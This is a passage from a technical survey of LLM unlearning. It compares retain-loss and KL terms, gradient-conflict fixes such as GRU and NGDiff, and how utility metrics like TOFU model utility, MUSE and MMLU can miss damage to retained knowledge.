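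Many experiments set $\lambda$ to 1. Changing $\lambda$ alters the balance between the two terms but barely changes the step size, because the usual optimiser, AdamW, rescales its updates.

### The retain loss and the KL retain term

The retain loss is the ordinary prediction loss on retained text, so it trains the model to predict the correct next token. The KL retain term trains the model to match the probabilities the original model gave to every possible next token, including the wrong ones.

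The difference is easiest to see in the scores that the model turns into probabilities. Let $p$ be the current model's probabilities for the next token, $q$ the original model's, and $e_y$ a list with 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others. The gradients with respect to the scores are

$$\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RT}}=p-e_y,\qquad \nabla\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=p-q.$$

Suppose the original model gave three tokens probabilities of 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05, with the first one correct, and unlearning has shifted them to 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. With respect to the token scores, the retain loss has the gradient (−0.4, 0.1, 0.3) and the KL term has (−0.2, −0.05, 0.25). Training moves the scores against the gradient, so both terms raise the first token's score and lower the third's. The retain loss also lowers the second token's score, while the KL term raises it, moving its probability back towards 0.15.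 If the model returned to its original predictions, the KL gradient would be zero, but the retain loss would still raise the correct token's probability towards 1. The KL term therefore has no effect on the first step, when the current and original models are identical.

| | Retain loss | KL retain term |
|---|---|---|
| Data | retained text with correct answers | retained text; the original model supplies the target probabilities |
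| Memory | only the model in training | also a frozen copy of the original model, or its stored predictions |
| Computation per retained example | one forward and one backward pass | the same, plus a forward pass through the original model |

For a model with 7 billion parameters stored at 16 bits each, the frozen copy takes up about 14 gigabytes. A developer can store the copy's predictions instead, but that requires storing a probability for every token in the vocabulary at every position in the text. NPO also needs the original model, but only to calculate one number per forget answer, which a developer can do in advance.

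Papers differ on which model comes first in the KL divergence. Maini and colleagues put the original model first, which penalises the current model most for lowering the probability of tokens that were likely under the original. Zhang and colleagues put the current model first, so the heaviest penalty is for favouring tokens that were unlikely under the original.

Evidence on which term works better is mixed. In *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, Wang and colleagues compared the two terms' gradients while NPO removed 5 per cent of the TOFU authors. The KL term did more to preserve retained knowledge, and they recommend it as the default. A third option, which holds the model's internal representations in place, was too unstable to help. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, got the opposite ranking when they made Llama-3-8B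 forget twenty real people. After GA, the model's utility on questions about other people fell from 0.61 to 0.24 with the retain loss and to 0.13 with the KL term. After NPO, it fell to 0.21 and 0.15 respectively. A developer would have to test both terms, because *Balancing Forget Quality and Model Utility* (Wang, Zi and colleagues, 2025) reports that the effect of each depends on the forget method and the size of the forget set.

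### When the two gradients conflict

Imagine a model with only two weights. At its current position, the forget loss has the gradient $g_u=(3,1)$ and the retain loss has $g_r=(-1,1)$. With a step size of 0.1, following the forget loss alone changes the weights by (−0.3, −0.1). The change in the retain loss is approximately the dot product of this step with $g_r$:

$$(-0.3)(-1)+(-0.1)(1)=+0.2.$$

The retain loss rises because lowering the first weight helps forgetting but harms retention. Two gradients *conflict* when their dot product is negative, as it is here (−2). Adding the retain gradient with $\lambda=1$ gives a combined direction of (2, 2), which leaves the retain loss unchanged to a first approximation and still lowers the forget loss by 0.8.

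A weight that keeps the retain loss from rising at one step can be too small at the next. If the forget gradient doubles to (6, 2) while the retain gradient stays the same, the sum becomes (5, 3) and the retain loss rises by 0.2 again. The developer would now need $\lambda=2$ to prevent the rise.

The two gradients do conflict in real models. *GRU* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tracked their cosine similarity, which is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, while a model was trained to forget 5 per cent of the TOFU authors. Under both GA and NPO, the similarity dropped sharply as the loss on retained data rose.

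They also state that the GA term tends to dominate the updates in gradient difference, and Li and colleagues cite them for this claim. The cosine measurements don't establish it, because they compare the gradients' directions and not their sizes. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* offers some indirect support. With a KL retain term, GA still reduced utility to zero when forgetting 5 or 10 per cent of the authors, in both Llama-2-7B and the smaller Phi-1.5. With 1 per cent to forget, Llama-2-7B kept a utility of 0.54, against 0.63 originally. However, Fan and colleagues' tests show that GA doesn't always overpower the retain term.

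GA may dominate the retain term because its gradient doesn't shrink as forgetting succeeds, while the retain gradient is small as long as the model predicts retained text well. The retain term therefore has a strong effect only after the model has got worse at predicting that text. This would fit the zigzag that Maini and colleagues saw with gradient difference, in which utility first dropped drastically and then gradually recovered while forget quality declined. NPO avoids part of the problem because its weights shrink as the forget examples become less likely, which increases the retain term's share of the update.

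### Projecting out or rebalancing the conflict

Gradient Rectified Unlearning (GRU), the method proposed by Wang, Wang and colleagues, removes the part of the forget gradient that would raise the retain loss. If the two gradients don't conflict, it leaves the forget gradient alone. Otherwise it projects that gradient onto the directions at right angles to $g_r$:

$$\tilde g_u=g_u+\frac{\max(-g_u\cdot g_r,\,0)}{\|g_r\|^2}\,g_r.$$

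This amounts to choosing a new $\lambda$ at every step, just large enough to stop the retain loss from rising. In the two-weight example, $\lambda$ is 1 for the first forget gradient and 2 for the doubled one.

A small batch gives only a noisy estimate of the retain gradient, so GRU uses a running average over recent steps. It also caps the length of the final update, because the guarantee holds only for small steps. The paper proves that, with a suitable step size, GRU reaches a local minimum of the forget loss unless the two gradients end up pointing in exactly opposite directions, which makes the projected gradient zero. But the proof assumes that the forget loss has a lower bound, and GA's loss has none.

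Bu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning as multi-task optimization*, rebalance the gradients instead. Their method, NGDiff, divides each gradient by its length before adding them:

$$\frac{g_r}{\|g_r\|}+\frac{g_u}{\|g_u\|}.$$

Neither term can now dominate through size alone. A small enough step along this sum lowers both losses, unless the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions. The table applies each rule to the two-weight example with a step size of 0.1.

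| Update rule | Retain loss, $g_u=(3,1)$ | Forget loss, $g_u=(3,1)$ | Retain loss, $g_u=(6,2)$ | Forget loss, $g_u=(6,2)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forget gradient alone | +0.20 | −1.00 | +0.40 | −4.00 |
| Sum with $\lambda=1$ | 0 | −0.80 | +0.20 | −3.60 |
| GRU | 0 | −0.80 | 0 | −3.20 |
| NGDiff | −0.08 | −0.17 | −0.08 | −0.35 |

NGDiff makes slow progress here because its combined gradient has a length of at most 2, so it needs a different step size from the other rules. Bu and colleagues set the step size automatically every ten steps by measuring the retain loss a short way ahead of and behind the current weights, fitting a parabola to the results and choosing the step size that reaches its lowest point.

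Bu and colleagues report that NGDiff gave 40 per cent higher utility on TOFU with Llama-2-7B, with comparable forgetting. GRU improved both utility and forget quality for every forget loss in its main TOFU tests, including GA, NPO and gradient difference. When GA was used to forget 5 per cent of the authors, GRU raised the logarithm of forget quality from −16.93 to −3.52, a large gain that still left forget quality below the usual threshold of 0.05.

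The methods also have drawbacks. Both need the two gradients separately, and GRU also stores a running average with one number for every weight in the model. GRU's two settings need tuning, and the paper's grid search covered 12 values for one and 7 for the other. Most importantly, both methods protect only what the retain batches represent. If the retained data doesn't cover a skill, its gradient won't show when a forget step damages that skill.

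### How much weight to give the retain term

Zhang and colleagues used NPO with a retain loss to forget 10 per cent of the TOFU authors, setting the retain loss weight $\lambda$ to 0, 0.5, 1, 2 and 5. Utility rose with every increase in $\lambda$. Forget quality also rose as $\lambda$ went from 0 to 2, which surprised them, since one might expect a larger $\lambda$ to improve utility at the expense of forgetting. It fell only when $\lambda$ went from 2 to 5.

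They conjecture that the retain loss preserves the templates and sentence structures of the answers, while NPO removes specific facts. The model would then give fluent but wrong answers, like the one that named Adeel Ahmed Riaz instead of Hina Ameen.

A retrained model behaves similarly, which is why this would improve forget quality. Yuan and colleagues asked a model that had never seen Hsiao Yun-Hwa's profile about her parents. Its answer described her father as a makeup artist and her mother as a research scientist, but in the profile he is a civil engineer and she is unemployed. GPT-4o classified 74 per cent of this model's answers about the forget set as hallucinations. Wang, Zi and colleagues also found that retain data often improves forget quality on larger forget sets, and offer the same explanation. Neither group tested this explanation directly, for instance by measuring template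 words and factual words separately.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the fall at a weight of 5 occurred because the NPO term had become too small. Its share of the total weight is a third at $\lambda=2$ and a sixth at $\lambda=5$.

The best weight for the retain loss also depends on how much the model must forget. When the model had to forget half of the TOFU data, standard NPO with a retain loss reached a forget quality of only about 0.001. Raising the weight to 5 brought forget quality above 0.05 and kept utility above 0.55. With 90 per cent to forget, a weight of 12 met both thresholds. These settings came from tuning against a retrained model, which a developer normally won't have.

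### Why retain terms fail against refusals

A retain loss works much less well when the forget loss trains the model to say "I don't know". Yuan and colleagues attribute this to the similarity between questions in the forget and retain sets. GA and NPO lower the probability of the forgotten answers and, as a side effect, that of retained answers, but a retain loss can counteract this side effect. Refusal training mainly raises the probability of refusals, so the model also becomes more likely to refuse retained questions, while the probability of their correct answers hardly changes. In their tests, the model's answers to retained questions deteriorated almost in step with its answers to forgotten ones, even with a retain loss.

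A model can stop giving an answer whose tokens remain probable on average if it begins its response differently. Suppose an answer has 20 tokens, each with a probability of 0.95 given the correct tokens before it. If refusal training cuts the first token's probability to 0.3 and raises that of a refusal's first word to 0.6, the model will usually refuse. But the average probability of the correct tokens falls only to 0.92, so the retain loss changes little.

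Yuan and colleagues therefore proposed the *answer-preservation loss*, which compares the correct answer $y$ to a retained question $x$ with a refusal $y'$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{AP}}=-\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

Its form resembles DPO, but it needs no reference model. The gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{AP}}=\mathbb{E}\big[W\,\nabla_\theta\big(\log\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)-\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big)\big],\qquad W=\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}}.$$

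Each step makes the refusal less likely and the correct answer more likely. The weight $W$ is close to 0 when the correct answer is far more probable than the refusal, one half when they are equally probable, and close to 1 when the refusal is far more probable. The protection therefore grows as the model comes closer to refusing.

The test on twenty real people shows how much difference this makes. Yuan and colleagues measured utility with questions about other people and forgetting with questions about the twenty. They also ran five general tests, including TriviaQA, a set of short factual questions. Higher is better in every column.

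| Method | Utility | Forgetting | TriviaQA | Average of five general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.61 | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Refusal training with retain loss | 0.00 | 0.82 | 0.25 | 0.49 |
| DPO with retain loss | 0.00 | 0.86 | 0.09 | 0.45 |
| DPO with KL term | 0.00 | 0.86 | 0.08 | 0.45 |
| Refusal training with answer preservation | 0.53 | 0.82 | 0.34 | 0.50 |

A utility of zero doesn't mean the model had lost every ability, because utility here is a harmonic mean of several measures and falls to zero if any one of them does. Still, the answer-preservation loss restored most of the utility on similar people without reducing forgetting. It improved the general average only slightly, and the TriviaQA score remained a third below the original. The retained examples were all questions about people, so they provided little training on other subjects.

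### When the original retain data is unavailable

In TOFU, the researchers know exactly what the model should keep and can train on it. Developers often don't, because they may not have the original training data or be able to identify everything in it related to a deletion request. Maini and colleagues expect that finding a suitable retain set will be a separate problem. They suggest using data close in meaning to the forget set, since related knowledge is most at risk of being lost during unlearning.

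The test on real people used a substitute of this kind. Yuan and colleagues didn't know what Llama-3 had trained on, so they built the forget set from the model's own answers about the twenty people. They used questions about twenty other people for the retain term and kept another twenty people for measuring utility. GA and NPO still scored low, so closely related data isn't enough by itself to preserve utility. With either retain term, NPO's TriviaQA score fell from 0.51 to zero.

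Unrelated data can help preserve general knowledge. In another experiment, Yuan and colleagues removed 10 per cent of the TOFU authors nine times in a row, so the retain set shrank with each deletion. Refusal training with answer preservation kept the model's answers about the remaining authors stable, but its knowledge of real authors and world facts collapsed in the last few rounds. Topping up the retain set to 2,000 examples from the sixth round on, using random samples from Alpaca, a public collection of general instructions and responses, prevented much of this loss. Closely related and general examples seem to protect different things, so a substitute set probably needs both.

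Some methods use no retained data. Wang, Wang and colleagues devised one called task vector rectified unlearning (TRU). For each forget example, TRU trains the original model further on that example and records how the weights change. Subtracting this change should remove the example. Before subtracting it, TRU adjusts the change so that it does less harm to the model's predictions on the rest of the forget set, which stands in for retained data. It then scales all the changes to the same length, averages them and subtracts the average from the original weights.

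When Llama-2-7B was trained to forget 10 per cent of the TOFU authors without any retain data, its utility fell from 0.63 to 0.47 with TRU, 0.29 with NPO, 0.12 with weighted gradient ascent and 0 with plain gradient ascent. TRU also had the best forget quality of the four methods, though its score was still far below 0.05.

Wang, Zi and colleagues instead use the original model's predictions on the forget set to decide what to preserve. Their method, RKLU, trains a copy of the model further on the forget set and finds which tokens' scores rise. It subtracts a multiple of each increase from the original scores and leaves the other scores unchanged. RKLU then trains the model to match these edited predictions, so the model learns to avoid "Karachi" as Hina Ameen's birthplace while still predicting the name of a city.

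They tested this on passages from the Harry Potter books, again without a retain set. They measured utility partly by perplexity ($e$ raised to the average prediction loss, so lower is better) on Wikipedia text.

| | Perplexity on Wikipedia text | Average accuracy on general tests |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 11.8 | 57.7 |
| GA | 1,014 | 41.6 |
| NPO | 21.5 | 56.5 |
| RKLU | 12.6 | 57.0 |

After NPO, accuracy on the general tests fell by about one point, while perplexity nearly doubled. A developer who checked only those tests would have missed most of the damage to ordinary text prediction.

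## How retained knowledge is scored

Whether a model has kept its utility depends on the measure, as the perplexity results for NPO suggest. Researchers commonly report the *model utility* score from TOFU, the retain-set score from MUSE, or scores on a few general tests. Each of these scores can stay high while the model's answers get worse in ways a user would notice.

### The nine numbers in TOFU's model utility

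Maini and colleagues ask a model about the retained fictional authors, real authors and general world facts. For each set of questions, they measure the probability of the right answer, the overlap in wording between the model's answer and the right one, and the *truth ratio*, which compares right answers with wrong ones. Model utility combines the resulting nine numbers and excludes questions about the forget set.

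Suppose a different author requested deletion, so the model should still know that Carmen Montenegro mostly writes historical fiction. For the question about her genre, TOFU contains the original answer, a paraphrase of it, and five wrong answers in the same form as the paraphrase, one of which gives "Romance" as the genre. GPT-4 wrote the paraphrase and the wrong answers.

For retained authors, the probability measure is the length-normalised sequence probability, $P(a\mid q)^{1/|a|}$, where $q$ is the question and $a$ an answer of $|a|$ tokens. For real authors and world facts, Maini and colleagues treat the question as multiple choice and divide the right answer's probability by the total for all the options:

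$$\frac{P(a_1\mid q)}{\sum_{i} P(a_i\mid q)}.$$

If the right answer has a probability of 0.3 and the others have 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05, the score is 0.6.

The overlap measure is *ROUGE-L recall*. The model writes an answer, choosing the most probable token at each step. The score is the length of the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both the model's answer and the right answer, divided by the number of words in the right answer. The matching words don't have to be next to each other. The original answer about Montenegro, "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of Historical Fiction," has ten words, and the table scores five possible replies against it.

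| Model's reply | Words matched | ROUGE-L recall | Right genre? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original answer, word for word | 10 | 1.0 | yes |
| The original answer, then "fiction" repeated fifty times | 10 | 1.0 | yes |
| The original sentence, ending in "Romance" | 8 | 0.8 | no |
| "Carmen Montenegro's primary literary genre is Historical Fiction" | 5 | 0.5 | yes |
| "Historical Fiction" | 2 | 0.2 | yes |

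The truth ratio uses the paraphrase $\tilde a$ because fine-tuning on the original wording may have inflated its probability. It divides the average probability of the five wrong answers $\hat a_i$ by that of the paraphrase:

$$R=\frac{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}P(\hat a_i\mid q)^{1/|\hat a_i|}}{P(\tilde a\mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}}.$$

For knowledge the model should keep, a low ratio $R$ is good, so model utility uses $\max(0,\,1-R)$. A model that assigns equal probability to right and wrong answers scores zero.

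Suppose the paraphrase and the wrong answers all have ten tokens and differ only in the one that names the genre. The model gives that token a probability of 0.6 in the paraphrase and 0.006 in each wrong answer. The probabilities of the other nine tokens cancel out, so $R=0.01^{1/10}=0.63$ and the score is 0.37. The score is low even though the model gives the right genre a hundred times the probability of any wrong one, because the tenth root compresses the difference. A score of 0.9 would require the right genre to be ten billion times as probable. This probably helps explain why the original model in Fan and colleagues' tests had a utility of only 0.62, even though it reproduced the retained answers almost word for word.

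### How the harmonic mean combines them

Model utility is the harmonic mean of the nine scores $s_i$:

$$U=\frac{9}{\sum_{i=1}^{9} 1/s_i}.$$

Maini and colleagues chose the harmonic mean for utility so that strong scores couldn't offset a very weak one. If eight scores are 0.8 and one is 0.05, the reciprocals add up to 30, so utility is 9/30, or 0.30. The arithmetic mean would be 0.72. Doubling the weakest score to 0.10 would raise utility to 0.45, whereas raising all eight of the others to 1 would raise it only to 0.32.

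Because model utility is a harmonic mean, it falls only slightly when a score that starts high drops. In Fan and colleagues' tests, NPO with a retain loss cut the overlap score on retained authors from 0.98 to 0.47. The score's reciprocal rose from 1.02 to 2.13, which by itself would lower utility only from 0.62 to 0.58. Fan and colleagues reported a utility of 0.57, a loss of 8 per cent.

The model probably lost much more than 8 per cent of what it knew about those authors. Maini and colleagues found that a Llama-2-7B that had never seen the TOFU profiles scored 0.36 for overlap on them, so 0.36 is effectively the zero point for this measure. Measured from there, NPO removed roughly four fifths of what fine-tuning had added. The comparison is approximate because the two groups tested their models separately.

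A badly damaged model can therefore pass a threshold on model utility. In *OpenUnlearning*, a shared code base for comparing unlearning methods and measures, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) discarded models whose utility had fallen by more than 20 per cent, which they considered unusable in practice. If a model's utility started at 0.62 and its other eight scores held steady, its overlap on retained authors could fall from 0.98 to about 0.22, lower than that of a model never trained on those authors, before the model would be discarded.

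### What probability and overlap miss

Maini and colleagues found that the overlap score can fall while the probability of the right answer holds steady. To calculate that probability, the program feeds the model the right answer one token at a time, so every prediction follows correct text. When the model writes its own reply, it continues from its own words, even if the first one is wrong. Refusal training can therefore make a model decline to answer while barely changing the average probability of the correct tokens.

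The probability of a correct answer can also fall without changing its overlap score. If the probability of each correct token falls from 0.9 to 0.4 but no alternative exceeds 0.3, the model still writes the same answer. The lower probability is an early sign of damage, because a little more unlearning could change the answer.

Five of the nine numbers are ratios: the three truth ratios and the multiple-choice probabilities on real authors and world facts. They measure whether the model still gives the right answer a higher probability than particular wrong ones. If unlearning lowers the probabilities of right and wrong answers of the same length by the same factor, none of the five changes, even if the model would now write something else entirely. The damage would show up only in the overlap scores and the probability on retained authors.

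In the table, a reply with the wrong genre gets a higher overlap score than two correct replies. Dorna and colleagues point out that TOFU's long answers let a model score well by matching the sentence pattern. To test how well each score detects knowledge, they trained 30 models on data containing a set of TOFU facts and 30 on similar data without them, then calculated how often a model with the facts outscored one without them. On this scale, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. ROUGE, the overlap score, got 0.79, probability 0.82 and a modified truth ratio 0.95. The facts came from the forget set, but overlap should have the same weakness on retained authors.

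Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning That Lasts*, compared ROUGE-L with human judgements of 360 replies and found poor agreement. When they gave a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, the question and the true answer and asked whether the reply was correct, its judgements matched the human ones almost perfectly. Using it in place of ROUGE changed the ranking of methods on RWKU. A language-model judge can recognise a correct answer in different words, but its own errors affect the score, and Yüce and colleagues warn that results may depend on which model is the judge.

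### MUSE's retain-set score

Lee and colleagues use a single measure. GPT-4 wrote questions and answers from excerpts of the retained text, and utility is the average ROUGE score between the model's replies and those answers:

$$\text{utility}=\frac{100}{N}\sum_{(q,a)}\mathrm{ROUGE}\big(f(q),a\big),$$

where $f(q)$ is the model's reply to question $q$ and $N$ is the number of questions. Many of the answers are only a word or a short phrase, which leaves less sentence pattern for a model to match than in TOFU.

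A score of zero means the replies share practically no words with the true answers. Gradient ascent and NPO without a retain term both scored zero on the news articles. Researchers still use the measure, and *GROM* (2026) again reports 0.00 for gradient ascent on both the news and the books. Intermediate scores are harder to interpret, because a model could score 45 by answering 45 per cent of the questions perfectly and the rest wrongly, or by getting about half the words right in every answer.

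The score also depends on the quality of the generated reference answers. In one example from Lee and colleagues, the question is which spell opens things, and the reference answer is "Portuguese". The wiki page apparently explains that the spell's name is Portuguese for "open". A model that correctly named the spell would score zero on this question.

The questions cover only the retained news or wiki pages, so the score doesn't measure whether the model still follows instructions or knows geography. Some researchers therefore add a general test. For example, *A mean teacher algorithm for unlearning of language models* (2025) reports MMLU accuracy alongside the MUSE score.

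### Four checks of general ability

Perplexity on ordinary text covers every token in a passage, so it registers broad damage to the model's predictions, but it can miss the loss of particular facts. If a passage of 1,000 tokens contains 20 that state facts, and unlearning makes each of those tokens 20 times less likely, the average loss rises by only 0.06, and a perplexity of 11.8 would become 12.5. Like the probability of a known answer, perplexity scores each token given the correct preceding text, so it doesn't show what happens when the model has to continue from its own mistakes.

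The usual program for scoring MMLU compares the probabilities the model gives to the four answer options and takes the most probable one as the model's choice, instead of grading a written reply. Random guessing would score about 25%.

The other two checks use text that the model writes itself. Singh and colleagues gave models instructions from AlpacaEval, a public set of everyday requests, and measured how varied the replies were. For pairs of neighbouring words, variety is the entropy

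$$H=-\sum_i f_i\log_2 f_i,$$

where $f_i$ is the share of all pairs taken up by the $i$-th distinct pair. A reply that repeats one word has a single distinct pair and an entropy of zero. A reply with 64 different pairs, each used once, has an entropy of 6. The *repetitiveness score* is a weighted average of this figure and the same one for groups of three words. Despite its name, a higher score means less repetition. It says nothing about truth, and a string of random words would score very well.

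For overall quality, Singh and colleagues had a language model rate the replies of the original and the unlearned model to the same request from 1 to 10. The *win rate* is

$$\mathrm{WR}=\frac{\text{wins}+0.5\times\text{ties}}{\text{wins}+\text{ties}+\text{losses}},$$

where a win means that the unlearned model's reply got the higher rating. With 30 wins, 20 ties and 50 losses, the win rate is 0.40. The original model has a win rate of 0.5 by definition, and a successfully unlearned model should stay close to it.

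With 100 comparisons, the standard error of a win rate is about 0.05, so a small difference, such as 0.46 versus 0.5, is hard to distinguish from noise. Win rates can also exceed 0.5. When Yüce and colleagues removed TOFU authors from Llama-3.2-1B, all eight token-weighted methods had win rates between 0.515 and 0.595. Unlearning is unlikely to have made the model more capable. The original model had been fine-tuned on TOFU's narrow set of questions, and perhaps further training reversed some of that fine-tuning's effect on its general style.

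### Why multiple-choice accuracy can hide damage

Suppose a model gives the options A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.50, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10, and A is correct. Unlearning then divides all four by 100 and moves the lost probability to a meaningless fragment such as "narr", which a model in Zhang and colleagues' tests kept repeating. Option A is still the most likely of the four, so the answer counts as correct, but a user who asked the model the same question in a chat would get "narr".

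The length of a reply also matters, because a multiple-choice question takes one prediction while an ordinary reply takes hundreds, each of which depends on the ones before. If a damaged model has a 1 per cent chance of falling into a repetitive loop at each token, it will do so in about 87 per cent of 200-token replies.

The table shows how much the measures can differ. Singh and colleagues ran the tests on LPF (a set of questions about little-known historical events) and RWKU, and Yüce and colleagues ran those on TOFU. JensUn is Singh and colleagues' own method, which uses a loss that can't grow without limit to train the model to refuse.

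| Test | Model | MMLU | Repetitiveness score | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LPF, Llama-3.2-3B | Original | 59.6 | 637 | 0.50 |
| | SimNPO | 57.7 | 101 | 0.10 |
| | JensUn | 57.7 | 625 | 0.48 |
| | RMU | 49.6 | 618 | 0.37 |
| RWKU, Phi-3-Mini | Original | 63.4 | 708 | 0.50 |
| | Gradient ascent | 57.2 | 69 | 0.01 |
| | NPO | 62.8 | 738 | 0.48 |
| TOFU, Llama-3.1-8B | Original | 66.6 | 546 | 0.50 |
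| | RMU | 65.3 | 540 | 0.51 |
| | JensUn | 65.3 | 236 | 0.11 |

On LPF, SimNPO and JensUn have identical MMLU scores, but the judge preferred JensUn's replies to the original model's far more often than it preferred SimNPO's. On TOFU, however, JensUn's replies deteriorated badly, even though it matched RMU on MMLU. On RWKU, gradient ascent kept 90 per cent of the original MMLU score, but almost none of its replies were usable. Singh and colleagues report MMLU mainly so readers can compare their results with older papers, and advise against using it to measure utility.

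*Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports similar gaps after removing four topics in succession, including the Challenger disaster and the Salem witch trials, from the 3-billion-parameter Ministral model. After NPO, the model's MMLU score rose slightly, from 65.3 to 66.0, but the share of retain questions it answered correctly in its own words fell from 53.1 to 41.4 per cent.

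MMLU is still worth running because RMU's ten-point loss on LPF does not show up in its accuracy on the retain questions, which fell only from 60.1 to 59.1. Fluent replies can also be misleading. NPO's replies on RWKU were about as varied and as well liked as the original model's, but its accuracy on retain questions about other public figures fell from 60.8 to 38.0.

A model that writes well on ordinary requests may still produce gibberish when asked about the removed subject. Peleg and colleagues used gradient difference to remove the same four topics from Llama-3.2-3B. The judge rated the unlearned model's replies to ordinary requests almost as highly as the original's, but 84 per cent of its replies to questions about the removed topics were gibberish. Dorna and colleagues run a gibberish detector on such replies and count the result towards utility. RMU had the lowest resulting utility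 score of eight methods on TOFU, although it did the least damage to retained answers in Yüce and colleagues' tests. Differences in tuning may also have contributed to this reversal.

### Choosing the model to compare with

A utility score needs a reference point, which can be either the original model or one retrained without the data to be forgotten. The gap between the original and unlearned models' scores measures how much utility users have lost. Scoring the retrained model as well shows how much they would have lost even with perfect deletion.

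The choice of baseline makes no difference on TOFU, where Fan and colleagues' original and retrained models both had a utility of 0.62. It matters a good deal on the books part of MUSE, because the retrained model did better on the retain set than the original, perhaps because it was fine-tuned only on the wiki pages. Lee and colleagues calculate percentage losses relative to the retrained model's score. For three of their methods, the table adds the loss relative to the original model's score. The *task vector* method trains a copy of the model further on the forget set, then subtracts the resulting change from the original weights.

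| Method, MUSE books | Retain-set score | Loss from original (66.9) | Loss from retrained (74.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task vector | 64.7 | 3% | 13% |
| NPO with KL term | 44.6 | 33% | 40% |
| NPO with retain loss | 22.8 | 66% | 69% |

The task vector barely changed this model. When asked to continue passages from the Harry Potter novels, it scored 99.7 for overlap with the real text, compared with 99.8 before unlearning. Most of its 13 per cent "loss" is a gap that existed before unlearning. Reporting both comparisons would make this clear.

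The baseline also affected how long Lee and colleagues trained. They stopped a run after the first epoch (one pass through the forget set) in which the retain-set score fell below the retrained model's, or after ten epochs if it never did. On the book data, the original model starts 7.6 points below the retrained model, so training ends after one epoch unless that epoch raises the score by at least 7.6 points.

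No retrained model exists for knowledge from general training, so the original model is the only practical reference. Das and Roy (2026), in *Where, What, and How to Forget*, removed hazardous knowledge from three small models and reported utility as a percentage of each original model's performance. Their utility score combined MMLU, three other tests of knowledge and reasoning, and WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia text. By this measure, Qwen3-8B kept 87.4 per cent of its utility after gradient ascent and 91.2 per cent after gradient difference.

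Such percentages can overstate how much a damaged model still knows, because guessing alone earns points on multiple-choice tests. In Singh and colleagues' LPF test, the model answered no retain questions correctly after gradient ascent and had a win rate of zero. Its MMLU score was 23.4, about what guessing would give, but still 39 per cent of the original model's 59.6. Subtracting the expected guessing score from both scores before calculating the percentage would reduce it to about zero.

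### Preserved knowledge or renewed memorisation

If an evaluation measures utility on the same examples used in the retain loss, a good score could mean that the knowledge survived unlearning. It could also mean that the model lost the knowledge and then memorised those answers again, while similar knowledge outside the retain set stayed damaged.

Peleg and colleagues' results illustrate this concern. They removed knowledge of the Challenger disaster from Llama-3.2-3B, using retain questions on related subjects. They then measured the percentage of correct answers the model gave to those questions and to others about the same range of subjects that it hadn't seen during unlearning.

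| Model | Retain questions used in unlearning | Held-out retain questions |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 27.7 | 36.0 |
| NPO | 76.5 | 20.8 |
| Gradient difference | 44.9 | 13.6 |
| JensUn | 26.9 | 36.0 |
| RMU | 26.1 | 37.6 |

NPO nearly tripled the model's retained-knowledge score on the training questions. The original model had got most of these questions wrong, so much of the gain came from new answers learned during unlearning rather than renewed memorisation. Unlearning also damaged related knowledge, and the model lost more than two fifths of its correct answers on the held-out questions.

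Peleg and colleagues note that methods trained on the correct retain answers were worse affected than those trained to match the original model's outputs, such as JensUn and RMU. This is expected because the retain loss, unlike the KL retain term, keeps raising the correct answer's probability beyond its original level. A retain score well above the original model's is therefore a warning sign.

On TOFU, this warning sign can hardly appear. The original model already reproduces retained answers almost perfectly, so relearning them can only return the score to its original level. Maini and colleagues saw utility drop under gradient difference and then recover. The recovery could have come from repaired general knowledge, relearning the retained pairs, or both. Dorna and colleagues also warn that TOFU's reuse of training questions may inflate its scores.

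Held-out retain questions would help to distinguish these possibilities. They cover facts that the original model learned but that the retain loss didn't include during unlearning. This makes them different from a hold-out set, whose examples the model never trained on. If accuracy falls on the held-out retain questions but not on the questions included in the retain loss, the loss has preserved only its own examples.

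A held-out question is a stricter test of retained knowledge the further it departs from the training data. Dorna and colleagues paraphrase TOFU's questions to test whether the model depends on familiar wording, but the model may still have been trained on the fact itself. MUSE is stricter because it uses separate retain data for scoring. RWKU also uses entirely different retain data for training and testing, and Singh and colleagues say this is why retain scores generally fell further on RWKU than on LPF.

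TOFU could offer a similar test without new data, because unlearning ten authors in five passes leaves most of the retained question-answer pairs unused. Scoring the used and unused pairs separately would show whether the model forgot more of the unused ones. A stricter test would leave all of some retained authors' pairs out of the training data used during unlearning, because training on some of an author's answers may help the model remember the rest. Both tests should include only questions that the model answered correctly before unlearning, since a wrong answer to any other question wouldn't be evidence of forgetting.

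## Which knowledge is damaged, and how damage grows with more deletion

Unlearning harms some retained knowledge more than the rest. TOFU's utility questions cover three subjects at increasing distance from the forget set: the remaining fictional authors, real authors, and general world facts. Maini and colleagues tracked the overlap score on each while using gradient difference, which is gradient ascent (GA) with a retain loss, to remove 5 per cent of the fictional authors from Llama-2-7B. As the score on the forget set fell, the score dropped sharply on the remaining fictional authors, less on real authors, and hardly at all on world facts.

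Maini and colleagues take this as a sign of *knowledge entanglement*, in which nearby facts depend on the same weights. The ordering held only while the model still worked. In other runs the scores ended up close together, but by then they were all extremely low and the model was producing gibberish.

In TOFU, the remaining authors resemble the forgotten ones in subject, and the model learned both groups in the same fine-tuning run, from answers written in the same style. Real authors share only the subject with the forgotten ones. The result therefore doesn't show which kind of closeness puts knowledge at risk. Developers need to know this to choose retain data and to test *adjacent knowledge*, which is close to the forget set in subject or form but should be kept.

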